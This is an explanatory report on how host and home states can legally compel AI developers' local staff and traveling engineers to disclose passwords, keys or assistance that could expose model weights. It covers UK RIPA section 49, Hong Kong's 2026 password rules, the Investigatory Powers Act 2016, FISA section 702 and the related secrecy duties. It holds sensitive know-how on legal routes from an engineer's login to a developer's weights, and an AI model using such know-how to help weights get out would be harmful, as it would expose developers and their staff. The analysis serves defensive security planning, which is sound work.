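# Legal compulsion of local staff and traveling engineers at multinational AI developers

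## How a state reaches an AI developer through its staff

The companies that build the most capable AI models employ people in many countries. Each of those countries can give orders to people on its territory, search them at its border, and detain them. This becomes a security problem for the developer when one of those people can log in to the systems that hold its models, because a state that controls the person may be able to use the login.

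Such a state would most want the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because whoever copies them can run the model. A stolen copy is valuable because using a model costs far less than making one, according to RAND (2024), a US research organization that interviewed 32 experts for its study of how to protect weights. Making a model takes enormous amounts of computation and training data, plus a good deal of technique. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. To use a stolen copy, a thief needs the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated to cost under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it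 from them. The thief also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

Model weights run to terabytes, too much for anyone to memorize, so a state that wants to get them through a person needs that person's access more than their knowledge. Know-how is easier to pass on, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey some of it.

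Suppose a model's weights are stored on a server in the United States and an engineer in London has access to them. She logs in to the server from her laptop with a password and a hardware token. The password, the token and the resulting logged-in session are all credentials, which are things that prove identity to a computer system. The server can check her credentials but not whether she is acting freely. An official in London who has no authority over the data center may therefore gain access to the server through authority over her.

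A compelled employee may not have access to the model's weights, because, as RAND notes, most work with a model does not require free read access to the full file. The file's size also makes unauthorized copying easier to spot or prevent. But a commercial model has to stay online for its customers, which makes it hard for the developer to isolate the machines that run it.

### What counts as compulsion

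The host state is the country in which a foreign company's office, employee or traveler is physically present. The home state is the country of a person's nationality or of a company's headquarters, so an employee and her employer can have different home states. For example, if a Canadian works in Zurich for a Californian company and flies to Tokyo for a conference, her host state is Switzerland until she lands, and then it is Japan. Her home state is Canada throughout, and her employer's is the United States. All four governments have some claim on her or her employer.

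Compulsion is pressure that a state applies through a legal duty, a search power or detention. Bribery offers the person something they are free to refuse. Recruitment appeals to a person's sympathies or ambitions, or begins earlier, when an intelligence service trains someone and helps them get hired. Theft takes information without asking the person for anything. For example, RAND mentions press reports that someone copied the laptop of Carlos Gutierrez, then the US Secretary of Commerce, during a trip to China in late 2007.

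RAND stresses that loyalty protects a company less than people assume, because a recruiter can pose as anyone and fit the story to the employee's own beliefs. Loyalty may not help much against legal compulsion either, because an employee who is entirely loyal and knows exactly who is asking can still face prison for refusing. Vetting new hires offers some protection against bribery and planted candidates, but very little against compulsion.

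Compulsion is not always easy to separate from other kinds of pressure. RAND's category of extortion covers both a petty criminal who threatens to stab someone and a state that threatens jail, but only the state's threat is compulsion in the sense used here. Persuasion can also turn into compulsion. RAND describes adversaries who talk a person into a small illegitimate act, such as copying one file, and then threaten to turn them in unless they keep cooperating. That threat is compulsion if the adversary is a government that can prosecute.

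RAND states that most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government trying to take weights in secret. It warns that a company will find it significantly harder to protect its weights if it is based in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations on their own soil. Its most extreme example is from Myanmar, where soldiers under orders broke into data centers across the country on the day of the 2021 coup and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Legal compulsion is much milder but relies on the same advantage, since the state is acting in its own territory and does not need to hide.

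### Pressure on a person and pressure on a company

The simplest form of pressure is to order an individual engineer to disclose a password, unlock a device or assist an investigation, under threat of a fine or prison. The order may come with a secrecy duty, a legal ban on revealing that it exists or what it requires. If the state sent the same demand to her employer, the legal department could ask what the law requires, offer less than was demanded, go to court, or answer that the local subsidiary does not hold the model weights. An engineer who receives the order alone faces a personal penalty and may have no lawyer who knows the field. She may also not be free to call her employer's lawyers.

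A traveling engineer comes to the state's officers herself when she crosses a border, usually with a phone and a laptop. RAND says that states often get into people's devices at airports, often under the guise of a security inspection. In one of its cases, US border officers detained Sidd Bikkannavar, an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, when he returned to the United States from Chile. They pressured him into letting them search his phone, even though NASA, an agency of the same government, had issued it to him. A company that receives a written demand for data can see what the state wants and check whether the demand is lawful. At the airport, the traveler has to decide on the spot without her employer present, and what the officers get depends on what she is carrying.

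Detention differs again because the state need not mention AI. It can hold an employee over a tax or visa question, or leave her free but impose an exit ban, which stops her from leaving the country whether or not she is charged with a crime. Officials can ask for access later, in conversation, without putting the request in writing. The employer then has no order for access to contest, so its lawyers will be arguing about the tax or visa question while the employee is unable to go home.

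A company can also fare badly when it receives the order directly. On June 12, 2026, the US government, citing national security authorities, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, gave no specifics of the security concern, and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the US use of export controls and said that companies now had to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality.

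Lawyers and money did not buy Anthropic any delay. But the company knew what the government had ordered and on what claimed authority, and on the same day it told the public, disputed the government's reasons and said that it was working to restore access. An engineer under a secrecy duty could have done almost none of that. (The comparison is one of procedure only. The directive told the company to shut people out of the models and did not ask it to hand anything over.)

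A host state could serve a legal order on a developer that has an office in its territory, but it may have reasons to compel an individual employee instead. The company may fight the order or publicize it, its local subsidiary may control nothing of interest, or its home state may forbid it to comply. Compelling an employee also attracts less attention. However, one engineer may be unable to access the model weights and may report the episode as soon as she is safe. The state may gain very little and be left with a closed office and a diplomatic dispute. Whether compelling an employee is worthwhile depends mostly on how much a single login gives access to.

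### Where the developers' staff are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have staff, or are hiring them, well outside the United States. The cities in the table come from the companies' own pages. OpenAI's are the places named in its job listings as of June 30, 2026, which is not quite the same as a list of offices. Anthropic's come from its May announcement of a Milan office (Anthropic, 2026) and an earlier announcement about its plans for Sydney. Those for Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, come from its careers page, *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity*, as of April 2026, and its release announcing a laboratory in Singapore.

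| Developer | Cities outside the United States |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (job listings) | London, Dublin, Paris, Munich, Madrid, Stockholm, Tokyo, Seoul, Singapore, Sydney, Delhi, São Paulo, Abu Dhabi |
| Anthropic (offices open or announced) | London, Dublin, Paris, Zurich, Munich, Milan, Tokyo, Seoul, Bengaluru, Sydney |
| Google DeepMind (locations) | London, Paris, Zurich, Montreal, Toronto, Tokyo, Bengaluru, Singapore |

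Sales offices and research laboratories expose a developer to different degrees, and much of these companies' work abroad is sales. Outside London, OpenAI's foreign job listings are mostly for sales, customer support, and engineers who help clients use the models. Exceptions include privacy engineering jobs in Dublin and hardware manufacturing jobs in Singapore. Anthropic's Milan team is there to work with Italian companies and developers.

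In February 2026 OpenAI said it would make London its largest research hub outside San Francisco, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). It had about 30 researchers there at the time, and the London team was contributing to its coding assistant Codex and its model GPT-5.2. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* quotes the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, as saying that London staff would "own key components" of its frontier research. The June listings fit that description, with London openings for a researcher on model training and for engineers in cloud infrastructure, infrastructure reliability and platform systems. ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push* puts the company's whole London staff at around 200, with room for more than 500 in a building due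 to open in 2027. Google DeepMind has around 2,000 people in Britain, according to City AM.

AI developers also do serious technical work elsewhere. Anthropic has described its Zurich office as research-focused. Google DeepMind's Singapore laboratory is to have research scientists and software engineers, partly to work on Gemini, its main family of models. Staff numbers abroad have also grown quickly. Anthropic (2025) said in November 2025 that it had tripled its staff in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in twelve months.

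Job titles do not show which files an employee can open, and a support engineer with carelessly broad permissions could matter more than a researcher with tight ones. Some OpenAI listings for jobs in infrastructure security and insider threat detection give the place of work only as "4 locations", so they do not show whether people abroad hold some of the more sensitive roles.

The table lists no office in China, so for these three developers, Chinese powers over people on Chinese soil matter mainly when staff travel there for work or to see family. The same is true of any other country where they have no office. An engineer based in San Francisco comes under the legal powers of each country she enters.

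### What is publicly known about compelled access to weights

RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. RAND calls these leaks and attributes neither to a state.

RAND's examples of extortion all come from outside the AI industry. Russia has been accused of forcing Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy for it by threatening to kill their families, and China has reportedly intimidated and coerced exiles around the world. Neither example involves engineers or model weights, but both show states threatening individuals to get what they want. RAND included a method of attack only if there was evidence of real use, most experts who commented judged it nascent but likely, or several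 experts said that unpublicized cases existed.

The lack of an AI example in that list is weak evidence that compulsion has never worked against a developer. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Cases of compulsion may also stay hidden because the law forbids the employee to talk, or because an employee who gave in doesn't want to. The study also dates from 2024, when the developers had fewer people abroad and less capable models to target.

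## Orders that bind an individual employee

Some countries let officials order a named person to hand over a password, and some let them order a named person to help with surveillance. Password laws generally apply to anyone who has the password, whatever their employer's business. Legislators wrote the surveillance laws mainly for phone and internet companies, so these laws may or may not cover an engineer at an AI developer.

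### Passwords and decryption keys in the UK

In the United Kingdom, section 49 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* lets officials serve a key disclosure notice on anyone they believe, on reasonable grounds, to have a password or decryption key. The notice orders that person to hand over the password or key, or to produce the data in readable form. The person does not have to be a suspect or a British citizen, and can work for any kind of company.

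Section 49 applies only to protected information, roughly data that nobody can read without a key, that has lawfully come into someone's possession or is likely to. Officials therefore cannot use it to go looking for data. The police may have seized the information in a search, an agency may have intercepted it, or somebody may have disclosed it under a legal duty. Data that reaches the police, the intelligence services or the tax authority by other lawful means also counts. A section 49 notice to the engineer in London who can log in to a US server would most likely follow a search of her home or office in which the police take away an encrypted laptop.

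The notice must be necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting crime, for the economic well-being of the United Kingdom, or, under a much looser test, for a public authority to exercise its legal powers or duties effectively. The person authorizing it must also believe that it is proportionate and that there is no other reasonably practicable way to get the data in readable form. An official who wanted to copy a foreign company's model for the benefit of British industry could cite economic well-being, but would have trouble showing that the notice was proportionate when the company had broken no law. An investigation into whether someone had used the model to plan an attack would meet the tests far more easily, and would give officials access to the same laptop.

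The official needs "appropriate permission" under rules in a separate schedule of the Act. The notice must be in writing or in another form that leaves a record. It must describe the data, state the ground for the demand, give the rank or position of the person who issued it and of whoever granted permission, and allow a reasonable time to comply. An engineer who receives a notice therefore has a record her lawyer can examine, which a traveler questioned at an airport usually does not. Failing to comply is a criminal offence under section 53.

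Giving the police a key can expose more than giving them the readable data they asked for, because a password may open other things too. In the copy of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* held by GUARDINT, a research project on the oversight of intelligence agencies, which shows the Act as Parliament passed it, section 50 sets out when the key itself is at issue. One case is where the person no longer has the data. An engineer whose laptop the police are holding cannot produce her files, so the police will want her password.

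Section 49 also exempts any key that is meant only for generating electronic signatures and has never been used for anything else. This exemption may matter more to engineers now than it did in 2000, because many hardware tokens and server login keys work by signing a random challenge from the server, which proves that the user has the key without revealing it. An engineer's lawyer could argue that such a key is a signature key and therefore exempt. A prosecutor could answer that the key's purpose is to open a server and that signing is only the means. The lawyer's argument may not help much in practice, because police who have seized the token already hold the key inside it and need only the PIN.

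### When officials must go to a senior officer instead

An engineer holds most of her credentials on behalf of her employer, and section 49 has a special rule for company keys. Suppose an employee has a key through her job, and the company or one of her colleagues has it as well. Officials may not normally serve the notice on her. They have to serve a senior officer of the company, which the Act defines as a director, manager, secretary or similar officer. If they cannot practicably reach one, they have to serve the most senior employee whom they can reach. (A parallel rule covers partnerships.)

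The rule that a notice should go to a director is a valuable protection for a developer, since a director can call the company's lawyers and is less likely than a junior engineer to give in at once. But the rule applies only if more than one person has the key. If the London office keeps a recovery key for every laptop, the company can also unlock the engineer's disk, so the notice should go to a director. If only the engineer knows the passphrase, officials may serve her directly. The rule therefore does little for personal passwords, which companies tell staff, for good reasons, never to share. A developer could bring more of its credentials under the rule by keeping recovery copies, but somebody could steal or demand those copies.

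The rule also works best when a senior officer is nearby, such as a director of the UK subsidiary who works in the London building. If all the directors live in California, officials may decide that they cannot practicably serve any of them and serve the most senior engineer in the office instead. That engineer may well have wider access to the company's systems than a director would.

Subsection 7 sets the rule aside in special circumstances, if serving the senior person would wholly or partly defeat the purpose of the notice. The obvious use is a fraud inquiry in which the director is a suspect and might destroy the evidence, but the wording does not require anyone to be a suspect. An agency that wanted to use the engineer's login could argue that telling a director would defeat the notice's purpose, because a well-run security team that heard about the notice would cancel the login within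 minutes. A court might read "special circumstances" more narrowly, but the engineer would have to decide whether to comply before the court ruled.

### Hong Kong's 2026 password rules

Hong Kong introduced a duty to disclose passwords in March 2026. According to the official announcement, *Nat'l security practical rules updated* (2026), the Chief Executive and the Committee for Safeguarding National Security amended the rules that implement Article 43 of the National Security Law, and the changes took effect the day they were published. A news report carried by Newswav noted that this procedure bypassed the legislature.

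Hong Kong police can demand a password, or help with decryption, from a person under national security investigation. They can demand the same from anyone they believe knows the password, and from anyone who owns, controls or has authorized access to the device, according to the Hong Kong Free Press summary in Information for Practice's *Hong Kong introduces new requirement for national security suspects*. That could include an administrator who manages a company's laptops remotely and is in Hong Kong when police seize a colleague's. The report on Newswav quotes the duty as covering "any reasonable and necessary information or assistance", which is broader than disclosing a password.

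A person who refuses faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to HK$100,000, according to Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2026). A false or misleading statement carries up to three years and HK$500,000. Some systems accept a duress password, a second password that opens a harmless decoy account or erases the data. An engineer who gave the police a duress password and presented it as the real one would risk a much longer sentence than if she had refused.

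Four days after the change, the Hong Kong government published an angry defense of the rules (HKSAR Government, 2026). It said that before requiring a password, police must under normal circumstances have reasonable grounds to suspect that a device may contain evidence of an offence endangering national security, and must get a search warrant from a magistrate. It said police could already search devices under a warrant, and that the amendment only saves the time needed for decryption. It denied that police could stop people at random in the street and demand their passwords. Critics quoted in the Newswav report called the powers "grossly disproportionate". The phrase "under normal circumstances" leaves open the possibility of searches without a warrant, and the government did not explain when those would be allowed.

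The legal ground for an order is narrower on paper in Hong Kong than in the UK, where a notice can be based on any crime or on economic well-being, but its breadth in practice depends on what the Hong Kong authorities treat as an offence endangering national security. The Hong Kong government's lengthy description of its safeguards also didn't mention any rule like the British one, which normally requires officials to approach a company's senior officers first. As with mainland China, the rules matter to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly when their staff travel to Hong Kong.

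The Hong Kong government also said that similar orders are allowed in the UK, Australia (Crimes Act 1914), New Zealand (Search and Surveillance Act 2012) and Singapore (Criminal Procedure Code 2010). It said that US federal and state authorities can require passwords "under specified circumstances" but did not name a US statute. A government defending itself will choose comparisons that suit it, and similar laws can differ greatly in who must approve an order and how a court reviews it. The list is still relevant to AI developers because they have staff, or plan to hire staff, in London, Sydney and Singapore.

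### Orders to help with surveillance in the UK

A state may also want an engineer to do something for it, such as copying a log, changing a setting or adding an account. The UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* provides for this under two types of warrant. An interception warrant allows an agency to obtain communications in the course of transmission. An equipment interference warrant allows it to interfere with devices, commonly called hacking.

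Under both warrants, the agency may require other people to help. For equipment interference, it may serve a copy of the warrant on anyone it considers able to help. An engineer who maintains an AI developer's servers fits that description, and her manager or a contractor might too.

An agency can ask more people to help with a warrant than it can compel. Under section 43, which GUARDINT also reproduces, a postal or telecommunications operator that receives a copy of an interception warrant must take all the steps the agency tells it to take, subject to an exception. Section 128, in GUARDINT's copy of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, puts a similar duty on telecommunications operators when the Secretary of State or the Scottish Ministers have issued an equipment interference warrant. Neither duty applies to a person merely because she received a copy. An engineer would have to be an operator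 herself, and that term does not naturally describe a salaried employee.

So an official can properly bring her a warrant that she has no enforceable duty to carry out under either section. She may not realize this, because a government warrant looks like a command and the limit on her duty is in a different section of the Act from the one that lets the official approach her. If she cooperates because she thinks she must, the state gets her help without having to compel her.

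Parliament made the same distinction in the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*. In GUARDINT's copy of the Act as passed, section 11 let officials serve an interception warrant on anyone who might be able to help, but only postal services, public telecommunications services and anyone who controlled all or part of a telecommunication system at least partly in the UK had a duty to comply. They only had to take reasonably practicable steps. Those who knowingly failed in the duty faced up to two years in prison, and the government could also seek an injunction. The phrase about controlling part of a system came closest to covering an individual employee, because a network administrator does that in the everyday sense. However, the phrase is more naturally read as meaning whoever runs a private network as a business or an organization.

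An operator can only comply through its staff, so a warrant served on the company may still become an engineer's task. Her manager then instructs her to do it, and the company knows what she is doing and can take legal advice. The Act's technical capability notices, which require changes to systems, also go to companies.

### Section 702 and employees in the US

US law comes closer to naming employees. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of companies in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the procedure. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification of how they will choose targets and handle the results. The Foreign Intelligence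 Surveillance Court approves the certification for up to a year. The government can then direct electronic communication service providers to assist, without seeking the court's approval for each target.

The definition of an "electronic communication service provider" in govinfo's *§ 1881. Definitions* lists several kinds of company and ends with "an officer, employee, custodian, or agent" of any of them. Congress added the word "custodian" in 2024. Read literally, the definition allows the government to address a directive to one employee instead of her employer. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's orders are classified, so outsiders can't easily learn whether the government ever does this.

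An employee who received a directive would have more opportunity to resist than someone who received a British notice. She could challenge it before the surveillance court. If she did nothing, the government would have to ask the court to order her to comply, and she could be held in contempt if she disobeyed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes these steps for providers in general, and they should apply to her too because the definition of a provider includes employees. Section 702 also protects those who comply from liability, for example if a customer sues over the disclosure of messages.

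The law bars the agencies from deliberately targeting any US person anywhere, or anyone known to be in the United States. They also may not target a foreigner abroad as a way of targeting a particular person inside the country. A French researcher in an AI developer's Paris office could therefore be a target while his colleagues in San Francisco could not, although messages between them might be collected. The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

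Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, the day after the House of Representatives voted 218 to 198 against a short extension, as IBTimes UK reported in *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Collection continues because the surveillance court had approved another year of it in March, and the law keeps existing orders and directives in force until they run out. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that they will run out on March 17, 2027. The definition that includes employees still applies to those directives.

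The Congressional Research Service gives reasons to doubt that companies could now refuse to cooperate because the law has expired, as some commentators have suggested they might. In a similar dispute in 2008, the surveillance court held that directives issued under an earlier surveillance law remained valid after that law expired, and that it could still order a company to comply. Once the current approval runs out, however, the government will generally have to go to the court for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, unless Congress acts.

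Congress may act before then. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described an effort in November to attach an extension to the annual defense bill before the newly elected Congress took office. The matter was unsettled on November 18. One bill introduced earlier in the year would extend section 702 unchanged. Another would narrow the definition of a provider and require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. The narrower definition matters more to company staff, because an employee counts as a provider only if her employer does. Since the warrant requirement covers only searches for Americans' communications, it would not protect a French researcher in Paris.

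### Whether an AI developer counts as a communications company

Key disclosure laws apply regardless of occupation, so an AI engineer can receive a section 49 notice in London or a password demand in Hong Kong. How surveillance laws apply to AI engineers is less straightforward.

The United States definition probably covers AI developers. It includes providers of remote computing services, which the Congressional Research Service paraphrases as public computer storage or processing over an electronic communications system. A company that runs a language model for paying customers over the internet is selling them processing, and it usually stores their conversations too. A developer outside this part of the definition could still fall under the category that Congress added in 2024, which covers any other service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to transmit or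 store communications.

That category is so wide that Congress had to add exceptions for hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Goitein (2026), in testimony published by the Brennan Center, complained that it lets the government compel help from "a dizzying range" of American companies and organizations. She is a critic of the program, but the wording largely supports her claim. An AI developer has servers, customer accounts and internal messaging, and it does not resemble anything the exceptions cover.

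The UK position is harder to judge because the binding duties depend on whether the developer is a telecommunications operator. A developer could argue that its customers send messages to a machine, not to one another, and that nobody would ordinarily call a chatbot a telephone service. The government could reply that the company carries text between its customers and its servers, keeps the conversations, and runs a private network between London and California. The 2000 Act gives this reply some support, because it extended to people who controlled private systems located partly in the UK. The answer may also vary by product, since a chat service in which several people share a conversation looks much more like a communications service than a model that a bank runs on its own computers.

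If the developer is an operator, UK law places the binding duty on the company, but a directive under the US definition could also go to an individual employee. The US clause would matter most for a foreign developer with staff in the United States, because the US government could struggle to enforce a directive against a head office abroad. It can order an American company directly, as it did in June when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models.

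### Whether the powers reach model weights

Communications laws fit an AI developer's customer conversations much better than its model weights. A chat log records what a person wrote, so an agency investigating that person can describe it the same way as an email. Weights are not a message, so a state that wanted them would have to use a power that covers other kinds of data, or find them somewhere they count as somebody's communication.

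Section 49 covers any protected information, so an encrypted file of weights could qualify if the authorities had lawfully obtained it. A laptop is unlikely to contain such a large file and more likely to contain a saved login or a cryptographic key for the server where the weights are. The police may then have everything they need to log in, but they would need separate authority to do so, because a section 49 notice requires the engineer to disclose a key and does not authorize anyone to enter a computer with it.

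An equipment interference warrant might supply that authority. An agency with a warrant to interfere with the server could argue that the weights were likely to come into its possession through a legal power, which is one of the conditions for a section 49 notice, and then use such a notice to demand the engineer's login directly. This is the most plausible legal route in the UK from an engineer to a set of weights, but a court would have to accept that a file behind a login is protected information even if the file is not encrypted. The agency would also have to justify entering a computer in the United States, where its warrant does not bind anyone and the intrusion may be a crime.

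An interception warrant could matter when a developer copies weights between data centers, because the weights then cross a network. The agency would collect encrypted traffic, and section 49 allows a notice for intercepted data. But modern encrypted connections usually create temporary keys and discard them afterwards, so the engineer would have no key to hand over. The same applies to anything else an employee lacks. When a US grand jury demanded an account holder's data from the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could provide only the dates when the account was created and last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

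Section 702 is poorly suited to collecting model weights. The agencies choose targets by identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses, and collect the communications associated with them. A model on a company's server doesn't belong to such an account. The exception would be a copy that a researcher abroad put in his own cloud storage with an American provider, because Apple reports that a FISA court order can require stored files. The researcher's messages about how to train the model are easier to collect and could give an agency know-how, but only if the information counted as foreign intelligence, which broadly means that it relates to foreign threats, national defense or foreign affairs.

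In Hong Kong, the police can require a password to search a device for evidence of a national security offence. They would still need some basis for treating the model, or what the engineer did with it, as part of that offence. As in London, an unlocked laptop may also give them access to a remote server, but the password rule does not settle whether they may use that access.

The table compares the laws by what they allow officials to demand from a person. "Operator" means a postal or telecommunications operator.

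| Law | Who can be served | Ground | What officials can demand | Approval | Penalty | Does it reach weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, section 49 | Anyone believed to have the key; normally a senior officer if a company also has it | National security, crime, economic well-being, or a public authority's legal functions | Readable data, or the key itself | "Appropriate permission" under Schedule 2 | Criminal offence | Yes, if the authorities lawfully have the data or are likely to get it |
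| Hong Kong, 2026 rules under Article 43 | Suspects, anyone believed to know the password, people with authorized access | Investigation of an offence endangering national security | Password, decryption, reasonable and necessary help | Normally a magistrate's warrant | One year and HK$100,000; three years and HK$500,000 for a false statement | Only if they are on a device that police may search |
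| UK, Investigatory Powers Act 2016, interception | Anyone may be asked to help; only operators have the enforceable duty | The purpose of the warrant | Steps to carry out the interception | Interception warrant | For operators; up to two years under the 2000 Act that came before | Only while they cross a network |
| UK, Investigatory Powers Act 2016, equipment interference | Anyone thought able to help; only telecommunications operators have the enforceable duty | The purpose of the warrant | Steps to carry out the interference | Warrant, for example from the Secretary of State | For operators | Possibly, though a server abroad raises further legal problems |
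| US, FISA section 702 (expired; existing directives continue) | Communication service providers, including their employees and custodians | Foreign intelligence about non-US persons abroad | Help in collecting a target's communications | Yearly court approval, then a government directive | Contempt, if the recipient disobeys a court order to comply | Hardly, unless a target stores or sends a copy |

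## Secrecy duties and what the employer can learn

Officials who want to use an engineer's login have a good reason to stop her from telling her employer, who would cancel it. Ordinary investigations need secrecy too, because a suspect who hears about a warrant may delete files or flee.

In the UK, a person who learns of a surveillance warrant must keep it secret, even if the warrant doesn't say so. A key disclosure notice imposes secrecy only if officials write that requirement into it, so an engineer who receives a notice without one can tell anybody.

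### UK surveillance warrants

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* has separate secrecy rules for interception, equipment interference and bulk acquisition. A bulk acquisition warrant requires an operator to hand over large quantities of records about communications, such as who contacted whom and when.

| Type of warrant | Who must keep it secret | What they must keep secret | Longest prison sentence |
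|---|---|---|---|
| Interception (sections 57 to 59) | Officials and police; operators and the people who work for them; anyone else who learns of the warrant from a disclosure | The warrant and its details, any requirement to help, the steps taken, all material obtained | Five years |
| Equipment interference (sections 132 to 134) | The same groups, except postal operators | The same, but material counts only if its form shows that it came from a warrant | Five years |
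| Bulk acquisition (section 174) | Operators with a duty to help, and the people who work for them | The existence and contents of the warrant | Two years |

The people who work for an operator include contractors, because the rules cover anyone "employed or engaged" for the purposes of its business.

The duty to keep interception and equipment interference warrants secret covers more people than the duty to help carry them out. An engineer who receives a copy of a warrant must keep it secret even if she has no duty to carry it out, whether or not her employer counts as a telecommunications operator. She could therefore lawfully refuse to help but still commit a crime by telling her manager why an official came to see her.

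If she tells her husband about an interception warrant, he must keep it secret too. Section 174 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, on bulk acquisition, does not cover people outside the operator's business. She would commit an offence under that section by telling him about a bulk acquisition warrant, but he would not commit that offence by repeating it.

Under section 134 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, as Parliament passed it, a person who reveals an equipment interference warrant commits an offence only if she knew that the disclosure was a breach. Section 59, on interception, has no such condition. An engineer who told her manager about a warrant, sincerely believing she was allowed to, would have a good answer to a charge under section 134 but a much weaker one under section 59.

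Both offences have a defence for someone who could not reasonably have been expected to prevent the disclosure after first becoming aware of the matter. This defence might protect a developer whose monitoring system automatically sent a record of the agency's activity to California before anyone in London could stop it.

### Whether an employee may tell a manager or a lawyer

Section 58 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* permits four kinds of disclosure about an interception warrant, and the rules for equipment interference are nearly the same. First, a disclosure may be authorized by the warrant, by the terms of any requirement to help, or by the person to whom the warrant is addressed, who is normally the head of the agency carrying it out. Second, people may make disclosures to certain oversight bodies, including the Judicial Commissioners, who are senior judges, and Parliament's Intelligence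 and Security Committee. The third kind covers legal advice and legal proceedings. The fourth covers official statistics and information about warrants that does not relate to any particular one.

Managers are not on this list, so an engineer who wants to tell her manager needs authority from the agency or a Judicial Commissioner. If the agency serves its demand on the company and needs staff to do the work, it will presumably authorize them to talk to each other. If it approaches only the engineer, it may not want her manager to know.

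It is less clear whether an engineer may consult the company's lawyer. The Act protects communications between a professional legal adviser and a client, or the client's representative, in connection with advice about the effect of the relevant provisions. An in-house lawyer's client is the company. If the agency has served the company, an employee who consults the lawyer on its behalf fits the exception well. If only the engineer has received a copy of the warrant, she would have to argue that she consulted the lawyer as the company's representative, and a prosecutor could reply that the warrant was given to her personally. She would be much safer hiring her own lawyer, though that lawyer could not simply tell her employer about the warrant.

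The UK government's *Interception of communications code of practice* narrows the exception further. A conversation with a lawyer must be about the effect of the interception rules or fit another of the four exceptions, and both sides must take reasonable measures to protect sensitive material. The legal exception also does not lift a separate ban on mentioning interception in legal proceedings, so an engineer who lost her job over an unexplained login could struggle to tell a tribunal what had happened.

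Operators can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight body, for advice at any time, according to the same code. A developer can therefore consult someone independent of the agency if it doubts that a warrant is valid or wants permission to tell its head office.

Disclosing a bulk acquisition warrant "without reasonable excuse" is an offence. There is no list of exceptions, but permission from the Secretary of State counts as a reasonable excuse, and asking a lawyer for advice probably does too. An employee who told her manager without that permission would be relying on a court to accept her excuse afterwards.

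### Key disclosure notices

Under the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, officials who demand a password through a section 49 notice can also demand secrecy only if they meet the conditions in section 54. Whoever granted permission for the notice must agree to the secrecy requirement, unless the official giving the notice had the power to grant that permission. The protected information must have reached, or be likely to reach, the police, the National Crime Agency, the tax authority or an intelligence service. It must also be reasonable to hide from a particular person how the authorities got the information, either to keep an investigation, an operation or investigative techniques effective, or to keep someone safe.

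The condition about how the authorities got the information could matter a great deal to an employer. If police take an engineer's laptop at the office in front of colleagues, they will struggle to show that they need to hide the seizure from the company. If an agency has copied the disk without anyone noticing, it can easily argue that the company should not find out. The employer is therefore least likely to hear about a notice when it doesn't know about the search that led to it.

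A secrecy requirement binds the recipient and everyone else who becomes aware of the notice. Breaking it carries up to five years in prison. Refusing to hand over the key carries up to two years, or up to five in cases of national security or child indecency. In an ordinary fraud investigation, an engineer could therefore face a longer sentence for telling her employer about the notice than for refusing to comply with it.

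The engineer may still talk to a professional legal adviser about the effect of the law, or to a Judicial Commissioner. She needs authorization to tell anyone else, which can come from a Commissioner, the terms of the notice, the official who gave it, or someone in lawful possession of the data. The official notes to the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* explain that these exceptions allow people within an organization to learn of a notice so they can carry it out, for example by retrieving a key. The exceptions do not give her a general right to warn her security team. Her lawyer should probably first request written permission to tell a named person at the company.

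The Home Office's *Code of practice for investigation of protected electronic information* (2010), revised in 2018, says that a notice with a secrecy requirement should tell the recipient that she may revoke any key she has disclosed, as long as she does not reveal why. Revoking the key does not protect an encrypted disk that the police already have, because the old password still opens their copy. But if she gave them a server login, revoking it stops them from using it. A developer can make revocation easy by letting staff cancel their own credentials at any hour without giving a reason.

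Some software automatically warns people when a key is no longer secure. If such software reveals the notice by itself, the engineer has a legal defence only if she could not reasonably have been expected to prevent it. Under the code, officials should try to find out beforehand whether she uses such software and what she could do to stop or delay the warning. An engineer who can switch off her own security alerts may come under pressure to do so. She can truthfully say she is unable to if only a team in another country can switch them off.

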